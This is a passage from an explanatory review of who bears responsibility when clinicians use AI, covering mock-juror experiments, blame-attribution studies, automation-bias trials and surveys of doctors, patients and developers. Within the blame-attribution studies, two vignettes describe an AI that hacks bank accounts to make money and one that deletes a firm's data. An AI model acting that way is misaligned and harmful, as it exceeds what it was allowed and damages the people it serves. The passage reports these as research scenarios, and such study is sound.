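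The group's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the exact results for the 282 participants. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) found a breach of the duty of care. When the radiologist read it first without the software and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did. Penn State's press release, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, says people were "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after a single reading, but the increase calculated from the preprint's figures is about 41%.

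The 53% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the plaintiff in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, so the double reading seems to cancel the penalty. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice, or for forming an opinion before the software could influence it. The experiment changed both at once. A version in which the radiologist read twice after seeing the flag would show which mattered.

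A hospital could not easily copy this arrangement with triage software, because the radiologist would guess from a scan's place in the queue that the software had flagged it. She would need a tool that withheld its result until she had entered her own. Another limit, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), is that nobody knows whether a double reading would help a radiologist when the software has also missed the bleed.

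### Dividing blame between people and software

In all these clinical experiments, participants judged only the doctor. Nobody asked them about the vendor, the committee that set the alert threshold or the manager who set the reading quota. The results therefore show what makes people harsher or more lenient towards a doctor, but not whether they would rather blame someone else. Some experiments outside medicine let participants make that choice.

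*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on bank lending with 1,801 people. Participants read about a team of two that approves loans, and an audit finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. One member is a person, and the other is either a second employee or an AI system. Participants are not told which of the two caused the mistake.

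People assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 to about 14 points on a 100-point scale. It appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. In one experiment, participants also rated how free each team member was to make its own choices. They thought the AI was less free, and this accounted for a little under half of the effect.

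Someone who believes that software cannot be responsible for anything has a good reason to reject an even split, so it is doubtful that such a split would have been the rational answer, as Nyilasy and colleagues think. They reason that participants knew nothing that pointed to either member. The sliders also left out the bank and the company that made the system, so participants could not blame either. The team did not preregister the experiments (publish its plan in advance). It lists healthcare among the areas that still need testing.

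Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 US participants to divide legal fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping call and an AI system that deleted a firm's data. Participants could assign fault to the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

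Three participants started from the same division of fault in one case, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third also left the AI with no share, but cut the company's to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

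How common such shifts are depends on who should absorb the AI's share of the blame. If the company should absorb all of it, some wrongly went to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 responses (73%). If the other parties should absorb it in proportion to their existing shares, the victim or the user took too much in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is safer, since the higher one treats simple rescaling as a mistake. If people judged a hospital case the same way, some of the blame they first put on the software would move to the radiologist, as the user, and the patient, as the victim, instead of the vendor, but nobody in this study judged a clinician.

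People sometimes blame an AI system more than the person using it. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. The 50 participants blamed the AI more and rated it better able to foresee the harm, at 68 out of 100 against 38 for the user. This fits the lending experiments if people mainly blame whichever party seems to have made the choice. A bleed detector that only flags scans leaves the choice to the radiologist. An agent that closed scans by itself might attract more of the blame, but that would do little for a patient who needed someone to explain the decision.

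### From a vignette to a verdict

Participants in these studies spend a few minutes on a story and answer alone, whereas jurors in a real trial hear expert witnesses from both sides, receive legal instructions from a judge and then argue with each other. The Nature Health participants did read a brief statement of the law, under which radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that other radiologists would ordinarily use, but no expert explained what that means for a faint bleed.

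Deliberation could make the AI penalty larger or smaller. Suppose a court drew 12 jurors at random from people like those in the brain-bleed experiment. The chance that at least seven would initially side with the plaintiff is about 56% if no AI was used and about 92% if the AI found the bleed. If the jury tended to follow its initial majority, deliberation would therefore magnify the effect. But a single juror who asked how often the AI's flags are wrong might undo it, if the error rate had been presented at trial.

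Hindsight is another difficulty for both mock and real juries. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits in Illinois and observed that jurors find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it themselves. Hindsight may explain why more than half of the participants sided with the plaintiff even when the story involved no AI. It could also explain some of the AI penalty, because a correct flag shows that the bleed was detectable.

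Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but Tobia and colleagues note that lawyers settle cases with a likely verdict in mind. The experiments may therefore help predict those negotiations, but they cannot establish who deserves blame. Even if 73% of people think a radiologist fell short, she may have read the scan as carefully as anyone could reasonably ask.

### The physician's dilemma

Doctors may change how they work because they expect blame, whether or not juries would blame them. Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers described the resulting dilemma in JAMA Health Forum in 2025. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they argue that hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors, but leave them responsible for deciding when to trust it. A doctor can go wrong by following bad advice or ignoring good advice, and often cannot tell which she has received.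 They call this an "almost superhuman" burden. They also cite research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators, as one would expect from Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone.

The mock-juror results suggest that rejecting good AI advice carries more legal risk than following bad advice. In the chemotherapy story, doctors who followed advice that turned out badly scored higher than those who rejected advice that looked right in hindsight. In the brain-bleed story, the radiologist was judged most harshly for dismissing a correct flag. A radiologist who wanted only to avoid lawsuits would therefore agree with nearly every flag. Baird makes this point in Penn State's press release and adds that patients would then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

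The invented hospital gives a rough idea of that harm. Its software raises 27 correct flags and 29 false ones in every 1,000 scans. In Geneva, trainees reading without the software missed six of the 278 bleeds that it flagged, or about 2%. At that rate, a radiologist who accepted every flag would find about one more bleed in every 1,700 scans and send about 50 patients for unnecessary follow-up. If the follow-up is only a second scan, a hospital might reasonably accept this. But it ought to decide openly, after comparing the harms, rather than leave the decision to radiologists who are worried about being sued.

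Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers want hospitals to take on more of the burden. They suggest checklists for assessing AI advice, records of when the advice was right, and practice on simulated cases. The records look especially useful because the radiologist could learn from them how often flags are wrong at her own hospital, and the same figure could help a jury judge her fairly. Checklists are riskier for her because a plaintiff's lawyer could use any step she skipped as evidence of carelessness, even if that step would have made no difference to the patient.

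## Experiments on whether clinicians can catch AI errors, and whether responsibility rules help

It is fair to blame a clinician for missing an AI system's mistake only if checking its output gave her a real chance of catching it. Experiments are needed to show how often clinicians have that chance. Researchers usually give clinicians deliberately wrong advice and look for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

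### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the product did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

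| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, not with no suggestion, so some of the difference reflects how much the correct suggestions helped. The product was also imaginary and gave 12 wrong suggestions in 40, so the results can't show how often real software misleads people.

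Another mammography experiment comes closer to the invented brain-bleed case, in which the software failed to flag the bleed. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. Readers also fixated less often and for less time in these cases, so they seem to have searched less, rather than seen the cancer and dismissed it.

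The trainees in Geneva found 89% of the bleeds that the software missed when they read the scans without it. If a wrong all-clear reduced detection by the same proportion as in the mammography experiment, they would have found about 49%. At the invented hospital, where the software misses three bleeds in every 1,000 scans, radiologists would then catch one or two of those three instead of nearly all of them. This estimate is rough because bleeds are not breast cancers and a missing flag may influence a reader less than an explicit all-clear.

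The same figures complicate the test of whether the radiologist should and could have known better. A colleague who rereads the scan for a review panel knows there is probably something to find, and may not have the software's all-clear in mind. If competent readers find nine in ten such bleeds on their own but only five in ten after a wrong all-clear, the panel will overestimate how much control she had. It would be fairer to compare her with other radiologists who read the scan after the same all-clear.

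### Explanations, training and language models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians catch more AI errors when the software explains its advice. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge the likely causes of acute respiratory failure in a series of short cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy was still about 9 points lower than without AI, and the small improvement could easily be due to chance.

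Other studies have had mixed results. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies of explanations or of ways to show the AI's uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits, but 22 found that some styles of explanation increased clinicians' mental workload or led them to rely too much on the AI.

Language models can explain any answer fluently, including a wrong one. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in which radiologists did best when the model explained its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to a language model if they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

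Physicians who have studied AI can still be misled by its errors. In a trial that NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did. Those who received answers with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free answers. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, indicates that the researchers chose errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. If the researchers judged this correctly, the physicians knew enough to catch the errors but often failed to. Because everyone in the trial had taken the course, it cannot show whether the course reduced the errors' effect.

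Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to help physicians catch AI errors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, it averaged about 15 points on those cases.

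The physicians could evidently correct some errors when a traffic light warned them which advice to distrust. This is weak evidence about whether they could have found the errors unaided. A radiologist who misses a bleed after an AI wrongly clears the scan has had no such warning.

All these researchers set out to produce mistakes, so their results don't mean that AI makes clinicians worse overall. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 76 of the 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI reported positive results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice made a correct decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds), while incorrect advice lowered accuracy below its starting level. Software can therefore improve a hospital's results while making its clinicians less able to catch the errors that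 remain.

Doctors in real clinics may also be more independent than these experiments suggest. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. They conclude that the doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote, but the comparison doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong answer.

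### Four statements about who is responsible

If clinicians miss errors they know enough to catch, a hospital might hope to make them more careful by telling them they are responsible. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch similarly suggests that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. Few researchers have tested this on clinicians, and Strong and colleagues found that studies often discuss accountability but rarely evaluate it.

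*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports an online experiment in China. Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed ten short cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, they entered a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning. If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise their own and rate their confidence again.

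The control group saw nothing about responsibility. A second group read that the physician was fully responsible for the diagnosis, and a third read that the physician and the AI shared responsibility equally. Whenever physicians in the fourth group disagreed with the AI, they saw a prompt to check the information and take responsibility for the final decision. Liu and Wu call this condition "dynamic responsibility". They also measured calibration as the gap between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy, so lower values are better.

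| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full physician responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal sharing | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Prompt at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The prompted physicians got about 72% of cases right, against 59% in the control group, a difference of 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The equal-sharing group did about 10 points worse than the control group, which could be chance (P = 0.07), but its calibration was clearly worse. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility may leave some of the thinking to the AI, and that liability pressure may not be enough to make them careful.

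Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference, but with only 24 people per group, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 10. Physicians also normally assume that they are responsible for their own diagnoses, so the control group may already have been working under the same rule.

A different problem affects the equal-sharing rule, whose wording is reported inconsistently. According to Liu and Wu's protocol, the physicians read that they shared responsibility with the AI system, but the published article describes the statements as dividing accountability between clinicians and the algorithm's developers. If the physicians read the protocol's version, they were told that half of the responsibility lay with software, which, unlike a developer, cannot answer for a decision. The result is therefore weak evidence against a rule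 that shares responsibility with a vendor.

### Why the prompt may have worked

The fourth group differed from the others in more than what it read about responsibility. It was prompted at the moment of disagreement and told to check. According to the protocol, it also saw how confident the AI was in its advice. Qazi and colleagues raised physicians' scores using accuracy ratings without mentioning responsibility, so seeing the AI's confidence level could account for some of the gain. To isolate the effect of responsibility, Liu and Wu would have needed a fifth group that saw the same confidence level and a prompt to check, with no mention of who was responsible.

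It is also unclear whether the physicians were catching the AI's errors. Liu and Wu did not plant any, and they do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right. The prompted and equal-sharing groups both agreed with the AI more and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did. If GPT-5.2 was right in most cases, the prompted physicians may have improved mainly by accepting its corrections. That would benefit patients, but it would not protect them when the AI is wrong.

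The two groups began with similar accuracy and changed their diagnoses about equally often, but the prompted group's final accuracy was 22 points higher. This supports Liu and Wu's interpretation. Unless the difference is due to chance, the prompted physicians were better at judging when to change their minds. Liu and Wu did not measure whether these physicians felt more responsible, so the study can't show whether that was the reason.

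A prompt of this kind appears only when the clinician and the AI disagree, so it can't catch errors they share. In the invented case, the radiologist saw no bleed and the software did not flag one, so the prompt would not have appeared. It also would not have appeared for half of the bleeds that the trainees in Geneva missed.

The setting was also unlike a hospital. ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the trial's registry entry, puts the whole session at about ten minutes, including the final questionnaire. That leaves less than a minute to read each case, make a diagnosis, consider the AI's reasoning and decide whether to revise, so "verify" can't have meant much more than reading the case again. All the physicians also committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which probably made them defer to it less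 than users of software that gives its answer first would.

The trial's documentation has some gaps and inconsistencies. The article describes simple randomisation, which would produce four groups of exactly 24 only about once in 900 tries, so the platform probably balanced the groups in some way the article does not explain. The article places the preregistration before data collection, but the protocol says only that it came before "formal analysis". ISRCTN lists the first enrolment on 1 December 2025, before ethics approval on 27 December. These may be clerical errors. An editorial notice in Liu and Wu's article calls the risk of bias low but advises readers to assess the main claims carefully, because the authors registered the trial only after it had ended.

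The result for the prompted group remains statistically significant after a strict correction for the six comparisons that Liu and Wu made between groups, but the difference between full responsibility and equal sharing (P = 0.047) does not. The trial is a good reason to test such prompts again with more people, but a weak basis for a rule about who should be responsible.

### What the confidence figures can mean

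The calibration results look even more impressive than the accuracy results, but they need some interpretation. Liu and Wu define calibration as the absolute difference between a physician's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and her accuracy, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose they calculated this for each case and then averaged. If r is the average confidence in right answers and w the average confidence in wrong ones, the prompted group's result would be

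0.717 × (1 − r) + 0.283 × w = 0.040

Even if the physicians had complete confidence in every right answer (r = 1), w could be no higher than 0.14. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and a rating of 2 already rescales to 0.17. For w to be that low, they would have had to know almost perfectly which of their answers were wrong and submit them anyway, which is hard to believe.

Liu and Wu more likely compared each physician's average confidence with her share of right answers. This fits the registry entry, according to which the calculation came after all the tasks. Even then, an average of 0.040 is surprisingly small. With only ten cases, a physician whose confidence exactly matched her ability would typically be off by around 0.1 by chance. The standard deviation, 0.084, is also twice the average, which is unusual for numbers that cannot fall below zero. The simplest explanation is that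 the published values are signed, so one physician's overconfidence cancels another's underconfidence in the average.

If so, adding each group's gap to its accuracy gives its average confidence: 74% in the control group, 79% under full responsibility, 88% under equal sharing and 76% in the prompted group. The prompted physicians were about as confident as the control group but were right more often. Their better calibration then mostly reflects their higher accuracy, and isn't separate evidence that they had become better at judging their own answers. The equal-sharing group looks worse on this reading, because its members were on average 88% confident in answers that were right only half the time.

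### Students and pilots who had to answer for their decisions

Psychologists tested similar ideas in aviation in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments in which students monitored a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that announced events that required a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce six events, these students missed 2.4 of them on average, while students without the aid missed 0.2. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors.

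In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Ordering students to verify the aid's instructions, adding a second crew member, and putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction did not reliably reduce errors. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six. But it did not help them catch events that the aid failed to announce, which are the closest match to a bleed that software does not flag.

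In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students read that a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about which engine was failing, and how reliable each source was. Given this evidence, they mostly followed the more reliable source. Skitka concludes that people follow bad advice largely because they do not look for other evidence, which fits the shorter gazes of the mammogram readers. Not looking for other evidence may also explain why a prompt at the moment of disagreement could work when a constant reminder did not.

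In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability helps. They made some students expect to justify their performance on different aspects of the task. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. This is better evidence than Liu and Wu's that responsibility makes people careful, although the participants were students and no patients or passengers were at risk.

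In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that making professional pilots accountable in a flight simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, whichever group they were in. That is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing warning signs that had not been there, so a clinician's sincere statement that she checked the evidence may not be reliable either.

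### When responsibility makes people more careful

These results are easier to reconcile if being told you are responsible differs from expecting to explain yourself to someone. The students in the 2000 experiment expected to explain themselves, which is close to accountability in the full sense. Liu and Wu's physicians read a statement on a screen, and nobody was going to ask them about their decisions. Their trial therefore shows little about hospitals where a colleague reviews disagreements every week. The pilots did face an experimenter, but they already had a professional duty to fly safely, so being accountable to the experimenter as well may have added little. The same could be true of experienced doctors.

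What people are responsible for probably matters too. A radiologist who must answer for accuracy has a reason to look again at an unflagged scan, but one who mainly fears a lawsuit may find it safest to agree with every flag, as the mock-juror results suggest. No experiment described here compared these two kinds of pressure on clinicians or followed clinicians long enough to see whether an effect lasts. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue might weaken the effect they found.

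A hospital therefore has little evidence that declaring its radiologists responsible for catching errors will make them catch more. Its review process gives them some control, since the very experienced readers in the mammography experiment resisted nearly half of the wrong suggestions. But they lose much of that control when the software is wrong, for reasons they may not notice. A radiologist who missed a bleed after the software wrongly cleared the scan can still be at fault, especially if she barely looked at it. However, the fact that the blood was visible is weaker evidence against her than it would have been if she had read the scan alone.

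## What clinicians, developers and patients say about sharing responsibility

In surveys and interviews, most clinicians and patients want a clinician to keep the final responsibility, and so do most of the few developers whom researchers have asked. Hospitals that hold clinicians responsible for AI errors are therefore mostly in line with what clinicians already believe. But the answers depend on what people are asked. Someone who says the doctor is responsible for a decision may still think the vendor should pay when the software gets it wrong.

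### Surveys of doctors and the public

Khullar and colleagues (2021) asked US physicians and members of the US public who should be liable for medical errors when doctors use AI, and let them name more than one party. The medical blogger Dr. Jayne (2021) reports in *EPtalk by Dr. Jayne 5/6/21* that 192 of the 750 physicians invited responded, all of them in internal medicine, oncology or radiology.

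In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* (2026), junior doctors said who would be responsible if something went wrong after the use of AI. The clinician alone was the answer of 38%. Another 24% chose the clinician and the hospital or health district together, 21% the clinician and the developer, 14% the hospital and the developer, and 3% all three. Nobody chose the developer alone. Adding up the combinations gives figures that can stand beside the American ones:

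| Party named, alone or with others | US public (2021) | US physicians (2021) | Sydney junior doctors (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 66.0% | 57.3% | 86% |
| Vendor or developer | 32.9% | 43.8% | 38% |
| Hospital or health organisation | 22.6% | 29.2% | 41% |

The American public named the physician twice as often as the vendor, while physicians named the physician only about 1.3 times as often as the vendor. The differences between the two groups over physicians (P = 0.020) and vendors (P = 0.004) are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference over healthcare organisations is borderline (P = 0.05). Physicians may be protecting themselves, and they may also know more about how much of the result depends on the product. More than half of them still named the physician, although with 192 answers the true share could be anywhere between 50% and 64%.

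It is unclear whether this difference persists, because the more recent surveys did not ask doctors and the public the same question. The Sydney percentages are consistent with a group of 29 doctors, in which one person's answer would move a figure by more than three points. In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), a survey of university students, at least half agreed that a doctor who uses AI is responsible for the resulting errors. Students on health courses did not differ significantly from the rest, but students have not yet been accountable for a patient's care. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025), a systematic review, found no consensus on legal responsibility among the studies that addressed it. A study in Oman found support for sharing it between physicians and manufacturers, for example, while an international survey found support for placing it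 mainly on physicians.

The hospital came last in both American groups. In the invented brain-bleed case, the hospital set the alert threshold and the reading quota, so a public that thinks mainly of the doctor and the vendor would overlook two of the most important decisions. The Sydney doctors named the hospital slightly more often than the developer, perhaps because they work under hospital rules every day.

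### Clinicians who accept responsibility, on conditions

Interviews involve fewer people than surveys, but they show what people mean when they say that the doctor is responsible. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 Dutch heart doctors, two of them still in training, and 20 patients. The interviews were about ARGUS, an algorithm that uses routine health records to identify patients with chest complaints who probably do not have coronary artery disease and may not need a scan. As with a bleed detector, its most dangerous mistake is to clear a patient who has the disease.

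Ten of the 11 doctors said that the clinician should remain fully responsible for the decision, but only 11 of the 20 patients did. This reverses the American pattern, in which the public was more likely than physicians to name the physician. The difference could be due to chance, because the Dutch sample was so small, but the questions also differed. Khullar's respondents said who should be liable for an error, whereas the Dutch respondents said who is responsible for a clinical decision. A cardiologist can regard a decision as hers and still want the vendor to pay for a faulty prediction. HealthExec's *AMA takes physicians’ collective temperature on current, planned use of AI* describes an American Medical Association survey of 1,081 physicians that is consistent with this. One of the physicians' main conditions for adopting AI was an assurance that they would not be liable for an algorithm's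 mistakes.

Some of the Dutch cardiologists were uneasy about answering for a system that is neither fully transparent nor perfectly accurate. One said that a directive requiring one action for every score above six and another for every score below it would put the cardiologist in a "straitjacket", and that the cardiologist would then no longer be responsible. This is a clinician's version of the control condition, and it also applies to the invented hospital. A radiologist there could accept responsibility for reading scans that the software has sorted, but she could reasonably refuse it if a policy required her to defer to every clear result. Responsibility would then move to the committee that wrote the policy.

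Physicians in Belgium described a similar tension more bluntly. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists, urologists and radiation oncologists at a university hospital in Liège, seven of whom had used AI in their work. When asked directly about AI-related errors, the physicians still said that responsibility stays with them, so the distinction between decisions and errors does not explain every answer. But they objected that they have no control over how the software works. One radiologist said that the software is not worth its price if doctors must supervise everything and remain responsible. The radiologist added that it would be better if the developers took the responsibility, but that this seemed unlikely.

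The radiologists in Liège also felt pressure to adopt AI. One said that the group did not need it but feared falling behind, and that it had not shortened the time they spent on each scan. This weakens the tracing argument as applied to radiologists. According to HIT Consultant, 85% of physicians in the American Medical Association's survey on augmented intelligence want their employers to involve or consult them when adopting AI.

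Others see little difficulty in assigning responsibility. One participant in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026), an interview study in cancer care, said that if a wrong interpretation reaches the patient, the error is always the radiologist's, because radiologists have to check the software's output. That would be fair if checking reliably caught errors, but in the mammography experiments even very experienced readers often missed them.

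Psychiatrists have less to check an AI's recommendation against, since they have no scan to look at again. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. One thought that a psychiatrist who left the judgement to a machine would be at fault if the patient then died by suicide. Several worried about the opposite case, in which the software flags a patient as a suicide risk but the psychiatrist disagrees after talking to the patient.

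The 27 German medical students and nursing trainees interviewed for *Responsibility and decision-making authority in using clinical decision support systems* (Funer, Liedtke and colleagues, 2024) also tied responsibility closely to having the authority to decide and enough professional experience. The interview guide for the nursing trainees, published as a supplement (Funer, 2023), includes a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. Funer and colleagues conclude that clinicians can meaningfully fulfil their responsibility only if their workplace and their knowledge allow it. A newly qualified doctor without the experience to question the software or the standing to overrule it would meet neither condition, even if hospital policy named her as the person responsible.

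### Why patients want a doctor to answer

Schneider, Liedtke and colleagues (2025) held three focus groups with 18 German patients for *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Each group discussed one hypothetical tool. Five people considered an app that predicts the course of chronic kidney disease, six a system that suggests incisions to surgeons, and seven an alert system for people who use a ventilator at home.

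The patients mostly thought that, as one of them put it, "whoever has the decision has the responsibility". They also mentioned manufacturers, developers and hospitals, but doubted that a patient could hold a company to account, because companies are hard to contact and the patient might have to prove that the device had gone wrong. One participant wanted the law to settle in advance that the surgeon alone is responsible, so that injured patients would not have to pursue the manufacturer.

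This is a good reason to want one person whom patients can reach, but it has little to do with whether the surgeon is at fault. A hospital could meet that need by answering to patients itself and then taking up the fault with the vendor. One participant doubted that doctors would accept the responsibility, given the risk to themselves, and another thought that managers concerned about a hospital's reputation would make it hard for doctors to refuse the software. Schneider and colleagues conclude that patients will tend to hold professionals responsible for wrong predictions, even though they know that professionals can hardly bear that responsibility.

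The Belgian patients had similar reasons. Koshmanova and colleagues surveyed 51 men with localised prostate cancer about a hypothetical tool that would combine blood tests, medical history and MRI to judge whether a patient needs a biopsy. Twenty-three were willing to use it, 23 were uncertain and five were unwilling. About half of the uncertain or unwilling men were highly concerned about accountability for errors, and about as many were highly concerned about losing human contact. In interviews with 16 patients, the researchers asked whether the doctor, the developer or both should be responsible for an error. The patients consistently wanted an identifiable physician who could explain what had happened, and they were more forgiving of a physician's mistake than of the software's.

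These patients mainly describe answerability, which does not require the doctor to be at fault. But the question they were asked left out the hospital, which might be able to explain more than the doctor could.

Four of the 20 Dutch patients would divide responsibility, with the doctor answering for using and interpreting the tool and the developer for the algorithm and its results. One other patient named only the developer, and another named the algorithm, although an algorithm cannot answer for its results. People in *Analysis of public perceptions on the use of artificial intelligence* (2024), a study of genomic medicine, reasoned similarly to the four. They compared AI with other medical devices and thought that makers should be liable for design faults, and users for misusing the device or misreading its results. Many were unsure about AI systems that make their own decisions.

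In the case of the missed bleed, this division would make the developer answer for the missing flag and the radiologist for her reading. It is clear and seems fair, but it does not account for why she missed the blood. If the missing flag led her to search less carefully, as the mammography results suggest it might, the developer's part of the error contributed to hers. The division also leaves out the committee and the manager. Drogt and colleagues similarly observe that sharing responsibility is less straightforward than many people assume because so many parties help to build and run these systems.

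Some patients take on part of the responsibility. Seven of the 20 Dutch patients said patients are responsible for giving accurate information. Three thought the doctor should answer for the algorithm's wrong predictions, but that the final decision about care and the responsibility for it belong to the patient. Giving the patient this final responsibility is easier to accept when someone is deciding whether to have a heart scan than in an emergency department, where a man with a headache cannot know what threshold the software uses.

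Patients also cannot ask about software they have never heard of. Of the 51 men in Liège, four said AI had played a part in their diagnosis, 35 said it had not and 12 did not know. One patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools are his own business, while another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. The physicians were divided too, and one radiologist feared that mentioning AI would make reports less clear. In Sydney, 89% of the junior doctors thought clinicians should tell patients about the use of AI. Not telling them may do no harm while care goes well, but after an injury the family could fail to question the vendor because they don't know AI was involved.

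According to *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (2026), a review of qualitative research, patients are often unsure whether developers, hospitals or clinicians would answer for an error, which makes them distrust AI. They also want to be able to challenge and correct AI's judgements. A patient who knew that a risk score relied on an outdated diagnosis could then challenge it before any harm occurred.

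### What developers say they owe

Researchers have paid less attention to developers. In *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, Nichol, Sankar and colleagues (2023) note that little research has examined how the makers of healthcare prediction tools think about harm, even though regulators seem to be moving towards relying heavily on self-regulation.

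In *Bridging perspectives*, Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki (2026) interviewed four doctors and five AI experts in Oulu, Finland, about AI tools in general. Most people in both groups held clinicians responsible for final decisions. The experts cited regulation, while one doctor said that nobody can yet trust what AI decides.

Some of the experts added the condition that developers must define clearly what a tool is for and teach clinicians to use it within those limits. If developers fail to do this, responsibility may shift back to them. By that standard, the vendor in the invented case would share responsibility for the missed bleed if it had shipped its update without telling radiologists that faint bleeds had become harder to detect.

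The doctors' experience suggests that developers often fail to meet this condition. One doctor said that AI experts cannot teach clinicians what the software does and does not do. Another described a project on MRI images in which the hospital had to test and implement the AI without support from the company that supplied it. One of the experts admitted that training everyone is really difficult. The developer assumes that a well-informed clinician will catch errors, and the clinician assumes that the developer has explained which errors to expect, so each is relying on work that the other may not have done.

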